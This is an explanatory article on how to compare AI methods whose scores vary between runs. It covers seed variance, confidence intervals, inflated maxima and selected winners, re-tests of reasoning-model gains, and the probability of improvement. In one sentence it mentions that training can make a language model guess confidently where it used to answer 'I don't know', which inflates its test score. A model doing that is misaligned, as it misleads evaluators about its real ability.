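# Comparing AI methods whose results vary from run to run: probability of improvement, probability of dominance and confidence intervals from few runs

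## Runs, seeds and what a reported score stands for

Many AI methods produce a different score each time they are run. A program that learns to play a video game may reach 60 points after one complete training and 90 after the next, with no change to its code. Deciding which of two such methods is better is therefore a statistical problem, usually with very little data. In deep reinforcement learning, three to ten runs per method are the norm, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Researchers do so few runs because each takes so much computing time. Five runs on each of the fifty-odd Atari games in a standard benchmark take more than 1,000 days on a graphics processor (GPU).

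Researchers can compare methods from only a few runs with older tools, such as the confidence interval and the p-value, or with tools newer to the field. The newer tools include the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random run of one method outscores a random run of another, and the probability of dominance, which extends it to several methods. All of these tools depend on the same basic ideas about what a score is.

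Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment such as a game and giving it numerical rewards for what follows. Over many attempts, the agent learns to collect more reward in the long run. The agent is not told the correct actions, so it has to try things out, and what it tries affects the data it learns from next. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts this point at the centre of the subject. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour comes from a neural network, and the network's adjustable numbers are called weights. A run is one complete, independent execution of a method, including training, and it yields one score on each task. A task is one problem in a benchmark. The Atari 100k benchmark, for instance, has 26 tasks, each a game.

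### Why two runs of the same method differ

In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) built a version of deep Q-learning, a method that learns Atari games from the screen image, in which they controlled every source of chance. Separate runs of it ended with identical weights. To study the sources separately, they then let one vary at a time and trained five networks on the game Breakout in each condition.

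Runs differ for several reasons. The network starts from random weights, and during training the agent explores by sometimes taking random actions. The environment may be random too. For example, one version of the Atari software replaces the agent's chosen action with its previous one a quarter of the time. The network also learns from random batches of past experience. Finally, a GPU does many additions in parallel, and their order can vary between runs, which changes the rounding in the last digits.

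| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
| Choice of training batches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |
| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% |

The standard deviation is a measure of how far scores typically lie from their mean. (The low mean in the last row reflects a harder version of the game, so only its spread is comparable with the others.)

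The GPU row is the most surprising, because a rounding error becomes a 12% spread in the final score. The five agents play identically for tens of thousands of steps, until the error changes one agent's choice of action. That agent then sees different screens, stores different experience and learns different weights, which changes its later actions too. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect, and it explains why all the varied groups drifted further apart as training went on.

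Each row of the table rests on only five runs, so the table does not reliably rank the causes of variation. The figure for the choice of batches is only 6.7% when each run is judged by its final score, but it rises to 21.5% when each run is judged by its best score during training, because a single network once scored over 200. The experiment also did not establish that starting weights matter more than exploration, since the difference in variance between those two groups was not statistically significant.

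Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this variation because its agents generate their own training data, but other methods vary too. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained image classifiers and forecasting models 100 times each, changing only the seed, for a total of 18,600 runs. Results varied in every experiment. Methods that do not train a network can also vary. GEPA, which searches for better prompts for a language model, makes random choices as it searches. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026), the baseline version of GEPA was run from three seeds with the model GPT-4.1-mini. Its mean score on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA was 58.2, with a standard deviation of 4.0. On another benchmark, IFBench, the standard deviation was only 0.8. The amount of noise depends on the task and cannot be known without running the method more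 than once.

### What a fixed seed fixes

Computers usually compute a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number, called the seed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that the seed fixes this sequence. Researchers usually get a new run by changing the seed. However, reusing a seed does not always reproduce the earlier run, and fixing the seed does not remove the problem of variation.

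Agarwal and colleagues tested whether reusing a seed reproduces a run. They trained DER, a method designed to learn Atari games from little play, once with each of 100 seeds, then repeated the training with the same seeds. If the seed had determined the result, runs with the same seed would have matched, and the correlation between the two sets would have been 1. They describe the correlation they found as "quite small" and attribute this to GPU arithmetic, which the seeds do not control.

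Results can vary widely even between runs with the same seed. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained a program to pick Taiwanese shares. They seeded every random source and confirmed that two processes with the same seed began with exactly the same weights. Yet five runs of one seed on one device finished between 83 percentage points below their benchmark and 307 points above it. In another of their experiments, two runs with the same seed returned 183% and 281%, while buying and holding the shares over the same period returned 240%.

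When a method calls a language model over the internet, the researcher's seed does not reach the provider's servers. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports eight runs of a search that uses such a model, all with the same search seed and initial samples. Scores differed between runs on 23 of the 120 tasks, and the number of tasks solved, by a strict count, ranged from 58 to 64.

With enough effort, a team can make runs repeat exactly. Lin and colleagues note that forcing the GPU to do its sums in a fixed order makes runs of one seed repeatable, but slower. Even then, the runs may repeat only on the same machine. When Nagarajan and colleagues moved their fully controlled program to a second computer, with a different GPU and different software versions, it produced a different learning curve. Exact repetition is still useful because it lets a second team re-create a suspicious result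 and look for the cause, which is Nagarajan and colleagues' main argument for it.

However, it cannot show how the method behaves with other seeds. In the first row of the table, all five runs of deep Q-learning on Breakout scored 146.7 because they were the same run repeated, so the lack of spread does not make that score a precise measurement of the method. The run also seems to have been a lucky one, since every group in which something varied had a lower average on the same version of the game, down to 108.6 for the group with different starting weights.

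Shared seeds have one legitimate use in comparisons. If two methods start from the same random draws, a lucky draw helps both, and subtracting their scores cancels part of the luck. *The Price of an Explanation* uses shared seeds this way for its smallest search budgets, where the initial samples matter a good deal. But this works only to the extent that the shared draws still influence the final score. In DER's case, runs of the same method with the same seed hardly agreed, so there is little reason to expect that runs of two different methods would.

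### A score as one draw from a distribution

The standard approach is to treat a method's score on a task as a random variable, with each run drawing one score from the distribution of scores the method could produce. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to one laboratory rat that has learned a maze, and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. One trained agent is too little evidence to describe an algorithm, just as one rat is too little evidence for a biologist to describe a subspecies.

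To illustrate the usual statistics, suppose methods A and B are each run five times on one task, where higher scores are better.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the five runs | 62, 70, 71, 74, 93 | 60, 64, 66, 69, 72 |
| Mean | 74 | 66.2 |
| Standard deviation | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| Standard error of the mean | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 59.7 to 88.3 | 60.5 to 71.9 |

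If a researcher ran each method only once, A would appear better by 33 points if the scores were A's 93 and B's 60, but B would appear better by 10 if they were A's 62 and B's 72. The researcher could get either result without making an error or being dishonest.

These are raw scores. Benchmarks with many tasks need a common scale, because 70 points may be excellent in one game and poor in another. A normalized score measures each result against two reference points. In Atari, these are usually random play, set to 0, and an average human, set to 1. If random play scored 20 on this task and a human scored 120, a run that scored 70 would have a normalized score of (70 − 20) / (120 − 20) = 0.5.

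A's mean of 74 is a point estimate, a single number given without its uncertainty. It estimates the true mean, the average A would reach over an unlimited number of runs. Another five runs would give another estimate, perhaps 69 or 77. The sampling distribution is the distribution of all the estimates that such five-run experiments could produce.

The standard deviation (11.5 for A) describes how much single runs differ from one another. The standard error (5.1 for A) describes how much the mean would differ from one five-run experiment to the next, so it is the standard deviation of the sampling distribution. It can be estimated from one experiment by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs, here 11.5 / √5. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) checks this rule on blood sugar in a sample of 36 people. The standard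 deviation is 30, so the standard error should be 30 / √36 = 5, and the means of 10,000 repeated samples have a standard deviation of 5.01. More runs shrink the standard error towards zero but not the standard deviation, because the method itself still varies as much. Since the standard error is always smaller, a paper that reports "74 ± 5.1" without saying which measure it uses can make an erratic method look reliable.

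A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Patterson and colleagues give the usual formula, which is the mean plus or minus t standard errors, where the multiplier t depends on the number of runs. For a 95% interval, t is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten. Habibzadeh's multiplier of 2, which is fine for 36 people, is too small for five runs. For A, the formula gives 74 ± 14.3.

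The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean. This share is called the coverage. The particular interval from 59.7 to 88.3 either contains A's true mean or does not. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that an interval contains the true value.

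The stated coverage also depends on the formula's assumption that scores roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, and real scores often do not. Of 122 score distributions that Coakley and Gundersen examined, 71 failed a test of normality. The departures were mostly mild for image classifiers and often severe for forecasting models. A's score of 93 is far from the other four, so some caution is needed here too. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, does not assume a normal curve but has its own problems with so few runs.

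The p-value calculation assumes that A and B are the same method under two names. The labels would then be arbitrary, and the ten scores would be equally likely to fall into any of the 252 possible splits into two groups of five. In 52 of those splits, the two means differ by at least the observed 7.8 points in either direction, so p = 52/252, or about 0.21. In general, a p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no difference and every other assumption of the calculation held. According to Greenland and colleagues, one of those assumptions is that nobody chose which analyses to present after seeing the results. The calculation assumes that A and B are equally good, so 0.21 is not the probability that they are.

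### Three questions that one number cannot answer

"Is A better than B?" can mean at least three things: which method has the higher average score, which is more likely to win if each runs once, and how sure we can be of either answer.

Comparing averages differs from comparing single runs because an average depends on how much a method wins by. If A's 93 were a 75, its mean would drop from 74 to 70.4, cutting its lead over B nearly in half. A's best run would still beat all five of B's, so the result of every comparison between single runs would stay the same. The probability of improvement is based on these single-run comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends reporting it, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) applies it to programs that search for better code.

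A method can have the worse average score and still win more often. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN, the standard form of deep Q-learning, on Mountain Car, a small control problem in which scores are negative and closer to zero is better. The mean was about −425, but hardly any agent scored that. Most scored around −450, and a minority did far better, at around −250. A rival that scored −440 every time would have a worse average but would probably beat DQN in most single-run comparisons. Someone who can train twenty agents and keep the best should prefer DQN for its occasional high scores, while someone who can train only one may prefer the rival.

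How sure one can be of the answer is a separate question, and it applies to both of the others. A's lead of 7.8 points is the best single guess at the difference in true means, but a 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 22. This interval uses Welch's version of the t formula because A's scores are more spread out than B's. The data are compatible with a small advantage for B or a very large one for A. Much of this uncertainty comes from the single run in which A scored 93. Five runs are too few to tell whether A produces such a score once in five attempts or once in fifty. If the other four scores are typical, A's true mean is about 74 in the first case and just under 70 in the second. Even in the second case, roughly one five-run experiment in ten would include a 93.

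## How apparent improvements arise from chance and from uneven evaluation

Comparing a method with itself is an easy way to see how much luck can distort a comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a standard algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to run. They changed only the random seed between runs. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group.

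The two average curves were far apart. A t-test across the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, so a reader who saw the curves under two different names would have thought one method clearly better. The p-value is hard to interpret because it averages over many points along the same ten curves. It also comes from only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, the most lopsided of which puts the five best runs in one group. The experiment therefore shows that two five-run averages of one method can differ this much, but not how often they do.

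*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already described a similar test with TRPO and another algorithm, DDPG. Random groups of five runs gave different averages there too. Five runs was a lot at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper.

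### One hundred runs per game on Atari 100k

Measuring how often luck misleads takes far more than ten runs. Agarwal and colleagues measured this on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only two to three hours of play on each of its 26 games. They trained five published algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. Including a variant of DrQ and some extra runs of DER, they completed 18,200 training runs, which took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time. Most published results on the benchmark came from three or five runs.

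The large pool of runs let them imitate small studies. For each algorithm, they randomly drew as many of the 100 runs as its published result had used: five for DER, OTR and DrQ, ten for SPR and twenty for CURL. They drew with replacement, calculated the score that a paper would have reported, and repeated this 100,000 times. To calculate the score, they averaged each game's normalized scores over the drawn runs and took the median of the 26 averages, as papers on this benchmark usually do.

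The medians varied widely from one imitation study to the next, and some published medians were much higher or lower than the average over all the imitations. OTR was ahead of DER in the published results, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be the better algorithm. Chance probably explains only part of the gap between the old and new scores. Some of it could come from the code, because Agarwal and colleagues had no public code for DER or OTR and wrote their own versions.

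Even with the same code, five runs can leave it uncertain how much two methods differ, and sometimes which is better. In a five-run comparison, the DrQ variant's lead over DER was estimated at between 0.01 and 0.21 points of normalized score, and SPR's lead over DrQ at between −0.09 and 0.18.

Using few runs also biases the median, meaning that it comes out too high or too low on average. Suppose a benchmark has three games, X, Y and Z. A method always scores 0.1 on X and 1.0 on Z, while on Y it scores 0 or 0.4 with equal chance. Its true averages are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, so the true median is 0.2. With one run per game, the median is 0.4 if the method scores 0.4 on Y, and 0.1 if it scores 0, because X is then the middle game. These two medians average 0.25, which is too high. If the method instead always scored 0 on X and 0.3 on Z, the true median would still be 0.2, but the one-run medians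 would average 0.15, which is too low.

In the Atari data, too, the size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm. SPR's expected median with five runs differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03 points. This bias was more than a third of SPR's average lead over the DrQ variant, which was 0.08 points.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the median needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers in the field often assume are enough. They also tested how many runs it takes to detect an improvement of known size, by comparing SPR with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. A 25% rise took 25 runs to establish and a 10% rise took 100. Even with no rise, two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%. This is partly because of the median, since other summaries of the same scores stabilize with fewer runs.

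### Overlapping intervals on the DeepMind Control Suite

Agarwal and colleagues also re-analysed nine algorithms on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot-control problems. Eight of the nine had been presented as improvements on at least one of the others, but the 95% confidence intervals for most of the algorithms overlapped heavily. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the runs and ranked the algorithms each time, most did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly beaten. The researchers concluded that many of the reported improvements were spurious, and their analysis of the Procgen games raised similar doubts.

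Overlapping confidence intervals are not enough to conclude that two methods perform equally well. Suppose each method's mean has a standard error of 1 point. Each 95% interval extends about 1.96 points either side of its mean, so the intervals overlap if the means are less than 3.92 points apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.41, so a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero if the means are more than 2.77 points apart. With a gap of 3 points, the two intervals overlap even though there is good evidence of a difference. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference in such cases.

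The rankings are better evidence, but they show only that the claims lacked support, not that they were false. The Atari runs show why this difference matters. With 5 to 15 runs, SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant, and a researcher might have reported that SPR brought no improvement, but more runs showed that it did.

### What taking a maximum does to a score

More runs would eventually settle every comparison described so far. But when researchers score two methods by different rules, for example by taking an average for one and a maximum for the other, more runs make the result more precise without correcting it.

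The best of several noisy scores is usually higher than a typical score, and the gap grows with the number of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, the best of ten 1.54 and the best of twenty 1.87. Method B from the earlier example has a mean of 66.2 and a standard deviation of 4.6. If those are its true values and its developers reported the best of ten runs, they could expect about 73.3, almost level with method A's mean of 74. The same procedure would add 17.7 points to A, because reporting the best run inflates scores more for methods whose results vary more.

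CURL's developers evaluated each agent ten times during training on Atari 100k and reported the highest score, instead of the usual score at the end of training. An agent's ability goes up and down as it trains, and each evaluation adds noise, so both raise the maximum. CURL had appeared to beat DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one. They also found strong evidence that DER is the better algorithm when both are compared on their end-of-training scores.

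Part of the lead of SUNRISE, another algorithm, came from picking the best settings for each game. Its developers tried eight configurations with three runs each and kept the best one separately for every game. Even if all eight were equally good, the highest of the three-run means would exceed the true mean by about 1.42 standard errors on average, or 0.82 (1.42/√3) standard deviations of a single run. Random errors partly cancel over 26 games because they raise some scores and lower others, but picking the best configuration biases the score upwards on every game.

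Agarwal and colleagues imitated the procedure on DER with a dummy setting that had no effect on the algorithm. DER's score still rose enough to account for much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement over it.

One practical argument for reporting maximum scores is that a user can train an agent ten times and keep the best one. Agarwal and colleagues answer that this is a different method, "train ten times and keep the best", which the researcher has tried only once. A fair test would repeat the whole ten-run procedure several times and give the rival method ten attempts as well.

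Some researchers have also picked the best of their finished runs. Henderson and colleagues noted that it was not uncommon for papers to report only the top few of several runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* mentions several codebases with tools that search for the best seed.

### Picking a winner among many candidates

A team can treat every candidate identically and still end up with an inflated score, simply because it tried many candidates and published the winner. Suppose 20 versions of a method are equally good, single runs have a standard deviation of 2.27 points, and the team runs each version five times. The standard error of each average is 2.27/√5, or about 1.02 points. The best of the 20 averages will typically be 1.87 × 1.02, or 1.9 points, above the true value. If the team tests 19 new versions against the original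 and accepts any p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. (This treats the tests as independent. They are not quite independent, because they all use the same runs of the original.)

The 2.27 comes from a real experiment of this kind. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of DPO, a way of training language models on pairs of better and worse answers, with five runs of each. The best version, ORPO, solved 53.9% of a set of school maths problems, and plain DPO solved 49.8%. The lead of 4.1 points had a p-value of 0.013, which would have looked convincing if ORPO had been the only alternative. Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, here 19, to give about 0.0026. No version beat plain DPO by that standard, and one, SimPO, was clearly worse, by 11.5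 points.

ORPO's results do not justify Li's conclusion that changing DPO's loss function, the formula that training tries to minimize, brings negligible gains. ORPO's lead is about twice what selection alone would typically produce, and missing a strict threshold with five runs does not show that the gain is zero. New runs of just ORPO and DPO would be a much better test, because ORPO's earlier luck would not carry over to them.

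*RLDISCOVER* (2026) took this extra step for two families of algorithms. Its system uses a language model to write new reinforcement learning algorithms and keeps the best of many candidates. The paper reports new scores from running the winners again. On seven of nine tasks, these were lower than the scores that got the winners selected, and on the other two they were higher. The drops were small, at most 0.071 on the scale used to rank candidates.

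A re-run also needs enough seeds to give a reliable average. On Mountain Car, one winner scored about −130 when it solved the task and exactly −200 when it failed. An early check with three seeds included two failures and averaged −178.6. A check with ten seeds also included two failures, but averaged −144.9. If the true failure rate is one in five, a three-seed check will include at least two failures about 10% of the time.

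### Re-tests of language models trained to reason

Since 2025, researchers have found that both chance and uneven evaluation contributed to claimed gains in a newer area, reinforcement learning for language models, where a model is trained on problems such as maths questions and rewarded for correct answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested many published models under the same conditions, running each model ten times on the 30-question AIME maths exams and three times on a larger test, MATH500.

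These were repeated exams, not repeated training runs, because nobody retrained the models. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers change between sittings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some models, with the standard deviation across sittings.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, before further training | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
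| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, before further training | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

Open-RS1, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR all started from R1-Distill. The gains of 10 to 15% reported for the Open-RS models on several tests disappeared in the re-test. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that most models built on R1-Distill were not meaningfully better than it, with DeepScaleR the clear exception. Reinforcement learning helped much more when it started from a model with less previous training. Oat-Zero, for example, scored 15 points higher than Qwen2.5-Math on MATH500, far more than noise would explain. But it gained almost nothing on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues see as a sign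 of overfitting to the older exam.

Their sceptical verdict is a little too strong in places. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of only about 2.3, so chance in sampling the answers does not easily explain it. They note that the gains on AIME 2024 lie within the range of scores that R1-Distill gets from run to run, but that range is the right comparison for a single run, and they averaged ten. On AIME 2025 the lead was 1.7 points, well within the noise.

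The re-test also doesn't show how much of each lost gain came from luck and how much from different testing conditions. One question on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points, so small changes matter. One model's score changed by up to 8 points when Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the test on different computers. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved scores by up to 15 points.

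A gain can also look too large because the baseline was scored too low, which has little to do with luck. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of them reported a score before training that was well below what other teams had measured for the same model. One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 even when the rewards were random. It gave the model's score before training as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. From that higher starting point, the gain would be about 6 points.

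A low starting score can result from a poor prompt, a tight limit on answer length or software that fails to recognise a correct answer. Training may then teach the model to handle the test's format, which a better prompt would achieve without training. But Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not re-test the trained models. Better testing might have raised the scores after training as well, so their comparison shows that the claimed gains lack good evidence, but not how large the real gains are.

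Weak baselines are common elsewhere too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed machine learning solved differential equations faster than numerical methods. In 60 of them, the results for the numerical methods were worse than they should have been.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes other kinds of uneven evaluation. Researchers may give the trained model a larger budget at test time than the baseline. Training may also make the model guess confidently where it used to answer "I don't know", which can raise its score without any gain in ability. If test questions were in the training data, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

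### Training the language model more than once

To measure how much luck affects training, researchers have to train the model again, not just repeat the evaluation, and several teams did so in 2026. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, as its baseline and ran it on an arithmetic puzzle with four seeds. Two runs collapsed to 7.7% accuracy and the other two reached 43 to 47%. A team that had used only two of these seeds could have reported an average baseline accuracy of about 8%, 26% or 45%.

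The paper's own methods, which adjust the difficulty of the problems during training, never collapsed in this way. The paper says they make training more robust, but four runs are weak evidence for that. A method that collapsed in a quarter of its runs would still show no collapse in four runs about 32% of the time.

Repeating an experiment with new seeds can also help show which of a paper's claims are better supported. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version on a maths exam. With one attempt at each problem, the modified version scored 1.0 point higher than GRPO in the main experiment, but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with two more seeds. With 256 attempts, only one of which had to succeed, it scored 4.4 points higher in the main experiment and 3.4 and 2.3 points higher with the other seeds. The gain with 256 attempts is more believable because it stayed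 positive with every seed.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, withdrew two of their claims after repeating their experiments. They were training an agent that operates websites from screenshots, and one task was to teach it to click on a button it kept missing. Five training runs produced agents that clicked correctly 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the time. Someone who had seen only the fourth run would have concluded that training could not fix the problem, as an earlier draft of the paper claimed. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, with this much variation, about a third of single-run comparisons would favor the worse method when the true improvement is of the size usually published. If results follow a bell curve, that error rate corresponds to a true improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations of a single run.

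Establishing a small gain therefore takes many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, given the variation it measured between runs, reliably detecting a 2-point gain would take about 99 runs of each method, and a 3-point gain would take 44.

The variation is not always so large, and some measures vary less than others in the same experiment. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a model trained to reason in Greek differed in accuracy by more than any change to the data or training recipe had produced, but all three reasoned in Greek every time and at similar length. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a gain of about 5 points from reinforcement learning on agent tasks, while three nearly identical training runs differed by only 1.6 to 2.0 points. Three runs give a rough idea of the spread at best, and one of these used a different learning rate, but chance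 in this stage of training is unlikely to explain a gain that large.

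## Probability of improvement: how often one method beats another

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one method scores higher than a random run of another on the same task, with a tie counted as half a win. For methods A and B, it equals

P(A > B) + ½ P(A = B),

where P(A > B) is the chance that A's run scores higher and P(A = B) is the chance that the two runs score the same. Papers often shorten the whole expression to P(A > B). A value of 1 means that A always wins, and 0 means that it always loses. Counting ties as half makes the scale symmetrical. If A's value against B is 0.7, then B's value against A is 0.3, and a method compared with itself gets exactly 0.5.

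### Comparing every run of A with every run of B

The true probability of improvement depends on all the scores the two methods could produce, so researchers estimate it from the runs they have. The standard estimate compares each of the N runs of A with each of the K runs of B, which gives N × K pairs. A gets one point for each pair it wins and half a point for each tie, and the estimate is A's total divided by N × K.

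In the earlier example, B's five runs scored 60, 64, 66, 69 and 72. A's runs did as follows against them.

| Run of A | Runs of B that it beats | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 60 | 1 |
| 70 | 60, 64, 66, 69 | 4 |
| 71 | 60, 64, 66, 69 | 4 |
| 74 | all five | 5 |
| 93 | all five | 5 |

A wins 19 of the 25 pairs, so the estimate is 0.76. The two methods can have different numbers of runs. In the Atari results that Agarwal and colleagues collected, one algorithm had 3 runs per game and another had 11, which gives 33 pairs per game. Normalizing the scores does not change the estimate, because only their order matters.

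Statisticians call A's total of 19 points the Mann–Whitney U statistic, so the estimate is U/(NK). MathWorld's *Mann-Whitney U Test* gives a shortcut for calculating U from ranks. When all ten runs are ranked together from lowest to highest, A's ranks are 2, 6, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 34. Subtracting the smallest total that five ranks could have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, gives 19.

The 25 pairs come from only ten runs, so they provide less evidence than 25 independent comparisons would. A's run of 62 accounts for four of its six losses. If that run had scored 73, the estimate would have been 23/25, or 0.92. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *U test* gives U a mean of NK/2 and a variance of NK(N + K + 1)/12 when two methods have identical score distributions. With five runs each, the estimate then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with a standard deviation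 of 0.10 for 25 independent comparisons.

The estimate of 0.76 for A is therefore only 1.4 standard deviations above 0.5. Of the 252 ways to split the ten scores into two groups of five, 56 give an estimate at least as far from 0.5, so p = 0.22. The difference in means has almost the same p-value, 0.21. An estimate from five runs of each method needs a confidence interval, which will be wide.

Ties are common when the score is a count, such as the number of exam questions solved out of 30. Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, compare the scores 2, 3 and 4 with the scores 1, 2 and 3. The first group wins six of the nine pairs, ties two and loses one. Counting each tie as half a win gives 7 out of 9, or 0.78. They describe this as a 78% chance that a random score from the first group exceeds one from the second,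 allowing partial credit for ties, but the chance of an outright win is 67%.

Other papers count ties differently. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, print a formula that gives no credit for a tie, which would make the same example 0.67. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* suggests giving full credit when the question is whether one method matches or exceeds another, which would make it 0.89. With full credit, two methods that always reach the same score would both get 1.0 against each other. On one of that paper's mathematical problems, for example, all three search methods found the same bound, 0.3521. The probability that one method matches or exceeds another therefore needs to be reported with the probability for the opposite direction.

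### From a significance test to a measure of size

Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, used the U statistic to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Frank Wilcoxon had proposed an equivalent test in 1945 but gave only a few values of the statistic's distribution. Mann and Whitney calculated tables for samples of up to eight in each group, and found that at that size the distribution is almost normal. They did not use U to describe how large the difference between two distributions is.

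In 1992, McGraw and Wong proposed measuring effect size, the size of a difference between two groups, as the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. They called this the common language effect size because they expected people without statistical training to understand it more easily than other measures. Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, repeats their example of height. The average young man in the United States was 69.7 inches tall and the average young woman 64.3, and a random man had a 92% chance of being taller than a random woman. Wuensch is not sure that this is easier to understand, since "naive persons have some funny ideas about probabilities".

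McGraw and Wong's calculation assumed normal distributions. Vargha and Delaney (2000) removed that assumption in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*. Their version, A, works for any scores that can be ranked, including tied scores. Ruscio and Gera also call it A, and other writers call it the probability of superiority.

Two groups introduced the probability of improvement to machine learning in 2021. Bouthillier and colleagues proposed judging a new algorithm by its "probability of outperforming" the old one, and Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting the average probability of improvement over a benchmark's tasks. Agarwal's team also released rliable, a software library that calculates it. Most statistical work on the measure appears under its older names.

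### What a probability of 0.75 means in points

If the scores of both methods follow normal curves, the probability of improvement depends only on their means, μA and μB, and their standard deviations, σA and σB:

P(A > B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)).

To see why, suppose we take one run of each method and subtract B's score from A's. The difference has a mean of μA − μB. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is σA² + σB², because the variances of independent runs add. A wins when the difference is above zero. Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. By symmetry, Φ(z) is also the chance that the difference is positive when z is its mean divided by its standard deviation. For height, where the standard deviations are 2.8 and 2.6 inches, the formula gives Φ(5.4/3.82) = Φ(1.41), or 92%.

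When both methods have the same standard deviation, the formula links the probability to the gap between the means.

| Gap between the means, in standard deviations of a single run | Probability of improvement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 75% |
| 1.33 | 83% |
| 2 | 92% |

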